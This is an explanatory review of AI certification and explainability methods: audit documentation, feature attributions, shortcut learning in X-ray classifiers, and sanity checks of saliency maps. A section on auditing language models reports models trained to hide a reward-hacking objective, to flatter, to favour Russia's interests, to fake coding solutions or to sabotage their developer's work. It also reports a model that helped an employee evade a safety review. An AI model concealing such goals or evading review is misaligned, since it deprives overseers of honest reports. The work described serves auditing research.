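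Brajovic and colleagues suggest deciding how much explainability a use requires before choosing a model. Where people need explanations that are guaranteed to be correct, developers may have to use only interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly.

### Four cards for a bicycle frame

Brajovic and colleagues wanted to help developers prepare for an audit while they were still building the system. They interviewed certification bodies, developers and employees whose work the AI would affect, and tried their approach on three use cases. They do not report the number of interviewees in the main text. One co-author worked at Audi.

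The result was a set of four "cards", which are structured checklists for the four main steps of development:

| Card | What developers record |
|---|---|
| Use case | The problem, the risks, and why a conventional solution would not be enough |
| Data | Where the data came from, who labelled them and how, how developers split them for training and testing, and known errors |
| Model | The design, the reasons for choosing it, the need for explainability, and the test results |
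| Operation | How staff monitor the system, who can overrule it, and how updates reach users |

The certification bodies asked for the justification on the first card, although the draft AI Act did not explicitly require it. The affected employees mainly wanted to take part in development so they could check for themselves that the system worked, but they also wanted to understand the reasons for its decisions. Developers record on the model card how much explainability the use requires and what they have done to meet that requirement.

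Brajovic and colleagues demonstrate the cards on an invented case to protect an industrial partner's secrets. A manufacturer makes about 5,000 carbon bicycle frames a year, and a defective one can break under its rider. A network inspects photographs of every frame, and a worker double-checks each frame it flags. Every hundredth frame also goes through a CT scanner, which detects defects reliably but is expensive. Manual inspection found 300 defective frames in the first year, and a partner supplied pictures of 200 more. The network should catch more than 99 per cent of defective frames, and more than 90 per cent of its alarms should be correct, but heat maps are optional.

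Even with these records, the manufacturer could follow its documented plan perfectly and not know whether the network meets its target. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one defective frame in a hundred, the manufacturer would have to test it on about 300 defective frames without a miss. That would leave only 200 examples for training. The CT scans would not help much either. If the network missed three of 300 defective frames a year, scanning one frame in a hundred would reveal a miss about once in 33 years. If it missed 30 a year, ten times what the target allows, scanning would still reveal a miss only about once every three years.

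The use case card also contradicts itself. According to one entry, defective frames might reach customers and hurt them. Another entry, on malfunctions that matter to customers, reads "No risk" because the company uses the AI only for internal quality control. Process evidence can therefore be wrong too, but an assessor can find this mistake by comparing two sentences, and she has no comparable way to find the mistake in an unfaithful heat map.

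### A catalogue that everyone uses and few enjoy

German developers already had a guide to assessing AI systems, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually called the AI Assessment Catalog. Its roughly 160 pages cover six kinds of risk: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. For each kind, developers analyse the risk and choose measures for the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and its operation. A developer who only wants guidance on data therefore has to consult all six parts. Brajovic and colleagues arranged their cards by development step to avoid this.

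According to Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, practitioners regarded the Catalog as a de facto standard in Germany but struggled with its length. It is designed mainly for final assessment and offers less help during development. Practitioners were also unsure whether following it would satisfy the AI Act. They had high hopes for the official standards still to come, although some doubted how useful these would be in practice.

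In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify a real system with the Catalog. They chose EmoPy, a program that recognises emotions in faces, partly because its code was public, fairly small and well documented. The Catalog gave their evaluation a clear structure but was cumbersome and time-consuming. A bigger problem was that EmoPy no longer had an active development team. The former lead developers answered questions, but the assessors had to find everything else they needed in old documents.

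This trial supports the case for process evidence more directly than the interviews do. Although the assessors could read every line of the code, they still depended on records and recollections of how people had built the system. However, the trial covered only one system, and Autischer and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress.

### Does the conclusion follow from the interviews?

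The abstract of *AI Certification* states that certification will rely mainly on process and presents this as a common theme of both studies. This is the authors' own synthesis. The body of the paper lists five points that practitioners made. Three concern the Catalog and the coming standards, and another is that trust is a key reason to seek certification. The remaining point is a wish for more concrete guidance, including technical tools and "clearly defined performance thresholds". The finished product has to meet such thresholds, so this is partly a request for product evidence.

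The XAI experts do not predict that certification will rely on process either. Besides using XAI to spot biases, they found two approaches most promising for certification: formal verification and models that are transparent by design, such as "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. An assessor would learn something about the product from either approach. Even the Catalog, which practitioners treat as their standard, is meant to support assessments that Fraunhofer IAIS calls "product-specific".

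The conclusion seems to have been reached by elimination. If neither explanations nor proofs can establish that a whole system is safe, and tests are too weak for strict targets, an assessor is left with the development process to examine. Certifiers may plausibly take this approach, since aviation did so with conventional software, but that is not evidence that it will work for a model whose rules nobody programmed.

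Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI, more cautiously describes process certification as a possible alternative or supplement to product certification. It adds that certifying a product often takes a combination of procedures. On that view, an assessor could examine Acme's process and still demand test results for the X11.

The agreement between the two studies is also weaker support than it seems, because the research teams overlapped heavily, with Fresz, Brajovic and Huber working on both. A team developing documentation for audits would naturally hear a lot about documentation. All the XAI experts came from three neighbouring countries that share a language, and all the interviews took place before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Brajovic and colleagues worked even earlier, from drafts of the law. Practitioners who were still waiting for standards may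 well change their minds about what they need once they have them.

The version of the XAI study that Fresz and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025 adds recommendations for policymakers and researchers but uses the same 15 interviews. Several other 2025 studies asked new people, though about different uses of explanations. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions about explaining and contesting the decisions of public-sector AI. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used a case about credit to ask legal experts what they expect of explanations under European data protection law. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) studied tools that generate design documents in regulated industries, and relied on participants' accounts of their work without observing them.

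These studies widen the range of people consulted, but their results do not easily apply to safety. For example, someone refused a loan may need to know which facts counted against her so that she can object. An explanation could help her do that without showing an assessor how often the model is wrong.

### Trust by understanding

Some engineers expect far more from XAI. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) call explainability "a core scientific instrument for certifying and auditing AI systems". They want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They argue that certifiers can learn little from a good test record about where a model stops being valid or how it will fail. In their view, a model whose reasoning agrees with known physics is more likely to have learned the real mechanism and to cope with new conditions. They compare using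 XAI to inspecting a structure.

Under one proposal, engineers would compare a model's explanations with conservation laws and other established knowledge. They would also test whether the explanations remain stable under unfamiliar and extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. Regulators could then examine the results as an audit trail.

The paper is a Perspective, an article that argues for a position, and it contains no interviews with certifiers and no example of a system certified in this way. Vinuesa and colleagues share the German experts' main worry, warning that explainability "can be illusory" and that explanations need rigorous validation, with metrics for faithfulness and stability. They list frameworks for such validation among the tasks for future research. They and the German experts differ mainly on whether that research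 can succeed, since nearly all of the interviewees doubted that anyone can measure explainability.

Their proposal is most convincing in their own field. Many of their examples come from fluid mechanics, where physics provides an independent check. If an attribution indicates that a network predicts the drag on a wing from air too far away to matter, either the network or the explanation is wrong, and the engineers have good reason to investigate. Agreement with physics is weaker evidence, because an unfaithful explanation can also look sensible. No conservation law describes what a miner looks like, so Acme would have to compare its heat maps with its engineers' own ideas of what the network should rely on.

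### Certification by logic

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, rejects XAI altogether. He takes explaining a model to mean understanding causally how it turns an input into an output, which he says nobody can do for an equation with millions or billions of terms. He argues that what XAI researchers call explanations are interpretations, which give people a subjective sense of what the model is doing. He asks who would be satisfied with a pacemaker whose workings had only been interpreted.

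He proposes to certify AI as engineers certify other technology, by specifying what a system must do, building it from parts and testing it against the specification. The system would be a chain of steps:

input → T₁ → T₂ → … → Tₙ → output

The early steps may be neural networks, but the decisive last steps should be deterministic and use knowledge that people have written down, such as logical rules or the laws of physics.

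Landgrebe's example is a chatbot for an electricity company. A customer writes that she wants to cancel a contract she has just signed. The system first translates her sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that draws exact logical inferences, then uses a list of synonyms to infer that "withdrawal" and "annulment" both mean revocation, and matches her request to a formula for revoking a contract. A rules engine carries out the request, or passes the sentence to a human if the system cannot match it to any formula.

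An assessor could read these rules and test them one by one, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the guarantee holds only, in Landgrebe's words, "so long as the translations" into logic are correct, and the translation may rely on learned models. If one of them misses the "not" in "I do not want to cancel", the theorem prover will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise, and the customer will lose her contract. Making the last steps deterministic does not prevent this, and a frozen neural network is normally deterministic too.

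The approach works best where the last step can catch an earlier error without relying on the learned part, as a two-metre scanner on the X11 would. Landgrebe acknowledges that purely statistical models are much more flexible than his hybrids, and that the choice depends on the requirements. Acme could write the rule "stop if a person is within two metres" in formal logic and prove that the controller always follows it, but the controller would still have to rely on the network to determine whether the dark shape in front of the machine is a person.

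## What faults can explanation methods find in a model?

Explanation methods are most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. Researchers have used four main families of methods to find such faults in image classifiers, medical models and language models.

### Four ways to explain an output

The best-known feature attributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a classifier takes a chest X-ray and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the patient is to be ill. Two features affect the output, a lesion in the lung and a marker that one hospital's staff place in the corner of their X-rays.

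| Lesion | Marker | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

For a picture with both features, the output is 0.8 higher than for a picture with neither. To divide up this 0.8, the method adds the features one at a time and notes how much each raises the output. If the lesion comes first, it adds 0.2 and the marker then adds 0.6. If the marker comes first, it adds 0.5 and the lesion then adds 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives

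lesion: (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

marker: (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55

The marker's share is more than twice the lesion's, although the marker has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The table shows that if the classifier reports illness for scores above 0.5, it will miss a lesion in a patient whose hospital doesn't use the marker, and raise a false alarm for a healthy patient whose hospital does.

With more features, the method averages over all orders in the same way. Twenty features already have about a million combinations, and a picture has many thousands of pixels, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values instead of computing them exactly. Someone also has to decide what a picture "without" the marker looks like, for example whether to paint the corner black or fill it with a patch from another picture.

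Gradient maps need far less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly, and a neural network can compute the gradients for all its pixels in a single backward pass. One version starts from a reference picture x′, blends it gradually into the actual picture x, and averages the gradient along the way. The share of pixel i is then

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of the output with respect to pixel i

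In the X-ray example, the formula 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5M + 0.1LM reproduces the table when L (lesion) and M (marker) are 0 or 1. As both increase together from 0 to 1, the gradient averages 0.25 for the lesion and 0.55 for the marker, the same shares as before. The two methods may disagree on a real network. Vinuesa and colleagues report that a gradient-based form of SHAP can score hundreds of millions of points in parallel. A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network layer by layer, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output.

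A heat map that highlights the marker does not show whether the network responds to its shape, brightness or position. According to Fresz and colleagues, researchers developed concept-based explanations because of this ambiguity. These explanations describe a decision in terms such as "striped" or "square-shaped". In a common version, an engineer collects pictures with and without printed letters and records the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each picture. She finds the direction in which the activations differ between the two groups, then checks whether shifting them slightly in that direction raises the output for "ill". The method tests only the concepts for which she has collected examples.

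Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. For the X-ray with both features, removing the lesion lowers the output to 0.6, so the classifier still reports illness. Removing the marker instead lowers it to 0.3, which changes the result. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "without the marker, this patient would have been classed as healthy".

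Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace the computation itself. A researcher might find units that respond to the edges of a letter, follow their connections to a unit that responds to the whole letter, and show that switching this unit off lowers the output for "ill". Because single units in large models often respond to many unrelated things, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They label each feature by the inputs that activate it.

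### Horses, aeroplanes and copyright tags

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to count, but he was reacting to his questioner's body language. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. Relevance propagation showed that the neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags until then.

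The researchers confirmed this finding by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Ordinary test scores had not revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that such classifiers will "certainly fail" in the real world. That is too strong in this case, because the Fisher vector classifier also used horses, riders and wooden hurdles.

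Inspecting heat maps one at a time takes a lot of work, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones. For the horse pictures it found four groups, two of which showed the model relying on the tag. It also revealed a fault in the neural network, the model that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

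### COVID-19 in the corner of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups announced models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many groups had collected X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. A model could then use any difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, as a sign of the disease.

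DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. The model did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse when tested on the first dataset. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers eventually audited hundreds of slightly different models.

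They first ruled out other causes. Simpler models generalised no better, and the drop remained when they counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They then made gradient maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture, or the shoulders. They also trained a network to produce counterfactual pictures by turning an X-ray of a healthy person into one that looked like a COVID-19 case, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

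To confirm that the markers affected the model's predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative picture. The swap raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative picture by a factor of about a million and lowered them for the positive picture by a factor of about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the odds for the negative picture more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive picture as much. These figures come from one pair of pictures, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

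The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) wrote in its announcement that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators". This overstates the evidence in the preprint, where some maps did highlight the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. One objection is that testing in other hospitals had already revealed the failure, and the explanations only helped to find its causes. They reply that such testing can miss a shortcut that also works in the new hospital. In both datasets, for example, sick and healthy patients were positioned differently in the picture, so a model could use position and still do well in a new hospital. The possibility of such shortcuts is the best argument for looking inside a model that passes its tests. It is also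 why the researchers attribute less than half of the model's performance to real signs of disease, although they inferred that figure and did not measure it.

### One fault, many products

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large general model trained by someone else, and add a small part for their own task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that the resulting model can inherit the foundation model's faults. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, to build another COVID-19 classifier. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, averaged equally over sick and healthy patients. It classified all the pictures from the American hospital correctly, but gave a false alarm for 40 per cent of the patients without COVID-19 in the more varied public source.

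An extension of relevance propagation showed that PubMedCLIP treated two pictures of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text on them. The researchers did not need to know where the pictures came from to find this, but they would have needed to know to compare error rates by source. They found a similar reliance on text in CLIP, the general model after which PubMedCLIP is named. A classifier built on CLIP sorted trucks into eight types with 85.0 per cent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put the same logo on every picture.

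Their industrial example resembles the bicycle-frame case. A simple inspection program flagged products whose photographs differed too much from photographs of good ones. The explanations showed that the program relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. A more sophisticated program, PatchCore, also got worse.

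### Finding faults in language models

Language models can take shortcuts too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and searches for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B model to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

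Gemma misjudged a function's output because it relied on what the names "max" and "min" suggested. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts.

In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review. CHIVE traced this to a line in the instructions that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A complete investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars.

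Faults are harder to find when a model hides them or shows them only in situations an auditor is unlikely to try. Researchers study this problem through auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret fault and others try to find it. In the best-known game, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model had learned to pursue "reward hacking", or getting high scores from its training process in ways the designers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

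People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Using interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, and it warns that what helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

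Two other studies tried to extract smaller secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models that played a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Asking for the word rarely worked, but reading the model's activations did. The researchers could also extract the word without access to the activations, by playing several rounds of the game and then writing the beginning of the model's next answer themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares methods with and without access to the activations on several kinds of secret. When one model refused to reveal a user's gender, its activations still contained strong signals for "female".

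AuditBench tests the tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four different ways, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per run, so its success rates are fairly generous. Some of the results were:

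| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the activations. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often failed to use the tools.

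Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

The tools helped the agent detect one model's scepticism of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. When a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, the agent asked about specific laws and found the behaviour in eight runs. However, with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 runs. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming tests, but the agent asked only general questions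 about coding and missed the fault.

These faults were all artificial. To study natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools often showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. The agent could read the activations but not change them, so the experiment does not rule out that interventions would work better.

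In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small part of an add-on to a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. They find that this reveals whether the model already had the behaviour. An auditor needs such examples but does not have to guess what triggers the behaviour. The method also found natural hidden behaviours in open models, but nobody has yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

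Some faults can be found without an explanation method. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a human auditor correctly sorted all five into saboteurs and harmless models within two hours by reading test conversations that an automated agent had produced. The agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and was overlooked among about 2,100 others per model.

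### What an assessor can do with a find

A confirmed fault can be a reason to reject a system or send it back for repair. Fresz and colleagues mention ISO 21448, a standard for hazards in road vehicles that can arise even when nothing is broken. It recommends analysing whether learned software bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion. It is easier to check if it specifies a test. Acme could edit the orange vests out of its test pictures, for example, and fail any network that then detects noticeably fewer miners. Developers may also be able to repair a model without starting again. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, tried removing the parts of CLIP that respond most strongly to text.

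Developers can also turn a discovered fault into a permanent test. For example, they could run DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap automatically on every later version of an X-ray model. Such a test can be small because it only has to detect a large effect under known conditions. If the bicycle manufacturer's network behaved like Kauffmann and colleagues' inspection program, it would miss about 12 of 300 defective frames if photographs were shrunk with the old method and about 78 with the new one, a difference that would be noticeable without testing thousands of frames.

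Many of these faults come from the data, so an assessor who finds one in a model can set requirements for how the developer collects and documents data. For the COVID-19 models, she could require that the images of sick and healthy patients come from the same hospitals and machines, and that the developer record where each image came from and how it was processed. She could then check this in the developer's records, without a heat map.

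Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train the real model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that can each recognise only one kind of irrelevant difference, such as sharpness. If one of them can tell the sick patients' pictures from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large collections and picks out pictures for a person to review. These checks can find only the differences they were built to find, so they might have missed the shoulders.

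Explanations are better suited to investigating accidents than to approving systems. Before approving the X11's network, an assessor has to consider every picture it might receive, but after an accident an investigator mainly needs to explain one decision or a short series of them. If Acme has kept the camera pictures and the exact version of the network, the investigator can run the network on them again, make a heat map and test any explanation she draws from it. For example, she might edit the cable reel in front of the miner out of a picture and see whether the network then detects him.

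CHIVE follows much the same procedure for language models. Because their answers can vary between attempts, it repeats each experiment 30 times, and a separate AI judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong and rely only on the measured effects of the edits. These effects do not show why training produced the behaviour. If the network detects the miner once the cable reel is removed, the investigator still has to check Acme's data records for photographs of miners crouching behind cable reels.

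## Why is an explanation not proof that a model is safe?

An assessor who approves the X11's network has to accept a claim about all its future decisions, for example that it detects any miner within five metres under the stated mining conditions. If D is the set of all pictures the camera could take under those conditions, the claim has the form

for every picture x in D, the network's output for x is acceptable

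A heat map explains the network's output for a single picture x. If a heat map leads Acme's engineers to a picture in D where the network misses a miner because his vest is grey, the claim is false. But good heat maps cannot prove the claim, however many Acme has, because D contains far more pictures than Acme can try.

Ordinary tests have the same limitation, but under the 3/λ rule they can support an upper limit on the miss rate. If Acme makes 3,000 heat maps and none looks suspicious, it can claim only that suspicious heat maps are rare. The network can base its output on the miner's pixels and still mistake him for a rock, so Acme would also need to know how often the network misses miners when the heat map looks fine. Acme can measure that directly by testing the network on the same 3,000 pictures.

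Unlike tests, an explanation could still give a reason to expect good behaviour on pictures nobody has tried. If Acme knew that the network recognises people by body shape, it could expect the colour of the vest not to matter. But the explanation would have to describe the network correctly and hold for other pictures too.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back towards the input, and made new maps after each step.

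Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when no trained weights were left. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training examples but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

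The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Integrated gradients averages gradients between a reference picture and the actual one. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. An assessor judging by eye could therefore have approved a heat map from a network that could not recognize birds.

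Later researchers qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method can fail on one task and pass on another, so Acme would have to run the test on its own network and pictures. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the map is correct.

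Methods other than heat maps can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples from sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and other methods. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In a small demonstration for the paper, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. The activations of a random network still carry information about the input words, so finding such information does not show that a network uses it.

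### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), researchers built faults into networks trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, then checked whether explanations revealed the faults. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every training picture of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to pictures from other classes changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

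When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes, but they were much less useful for the blur. The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the average was 0.71 for faulty networks and 0.76 for sound ones, so the maps highlighted the tag at least as strongly when the network was ignoring it.

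An assessor who suspects nothing may look only at pictures without the tag. The researchers compared the maps that faulty and sound networks produced for such pictures and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their results are less clear than that, because most of the scores showed only weak similarity between the maps. But an assessor normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference alone would not point to a missing tag.

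The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings for faulty networks:

| What participants saw besides the predictions | No warning about false cues | Warned about false cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
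| Gradient-based heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based explanations | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had received a warning and saw concept-based explanations tended to reject the network. Showing people influential training pictures lowered the rating for sound networks to 3 as well, so it hardly helped them tell sound networks from flawed ones.

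Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the source tags on horse photographs without having suspected them, but their pictures contained the tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with another way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown cue, and its subtitle says that some may. Even if an explanation contains the information, a person still has to notice it. In the AuditBench experiments of 2026, the agent also did not know the hidden behaviours in advance, and the mixed results for interpretability tools agree with the earlier finding more than they contradict it.

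### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had pushed the model towards refusal and another showed that it had pushed the model towards approval.

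The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-ranked words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input) ranked whole regions similarly, with a correlation of about 0.9, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

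In a separate study, participants compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In 86 per cent of responses, they either settled disagreements between the explanations by arbitrary rules, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Two explanation methods can give the same feature different scores and both be correct, because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output that rises with a feature and then levels off. Once it has levelled off, the gradient is almost zero, because a small increase in the feature barely changes the output. Integrated gradients gives the feature most of the credit, because the output would have been low without it. An assessor who receives one of these scores without being told what it measures can easily draw the wrong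 conclusion.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the amount of disagreement adjustable. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. But agreement is worth less to an assessor if the developer trained for it, because the methods may agree on a wrong explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint whose proof has been checked by a computer program, suggests that better software will not remove all disagreement when features are correlated. Suppose vests and helmets always appear together in Acme's training pictures. One network may learn to rely more on the vest and another, equally accurate, more on the helmet. Any single ranking of the two features would then be wrong about one of the networks, unless it left them unranked. Acme would therefore need a new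 explanation each time it retrained the network.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed valued explanation methods for their theoretical guarantees, especially those of integrated gradients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined how useful these guarantees are for methods that are complete and linear, as both SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for a reference picture, or the average output over several reference pictures. It is linear if it treats each feature on its own when the features do not interact.

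A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the feature be the brightness of a lamp, with darkness, 0, as the reference. Two networks both give an output of 0.1 at brightness 0 and 0.7 at brightness 0.6. Any complete method must give brightness the same share for both:

0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

But if the lamp gets slightly brighter, the first network's output may rise while the second's falls. Acme cannot determine which will happen from the share, because the share depends only on the two end points. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with many features. For almost any two ways a model might behave near an input, they can construct two models, one behaving each way, that receive the same attribution.

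Suppose an assessor wants to use attributions to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a network that responds, and her specificity is the chance that she clears one that doesn't. In the worst case over all the models considered,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

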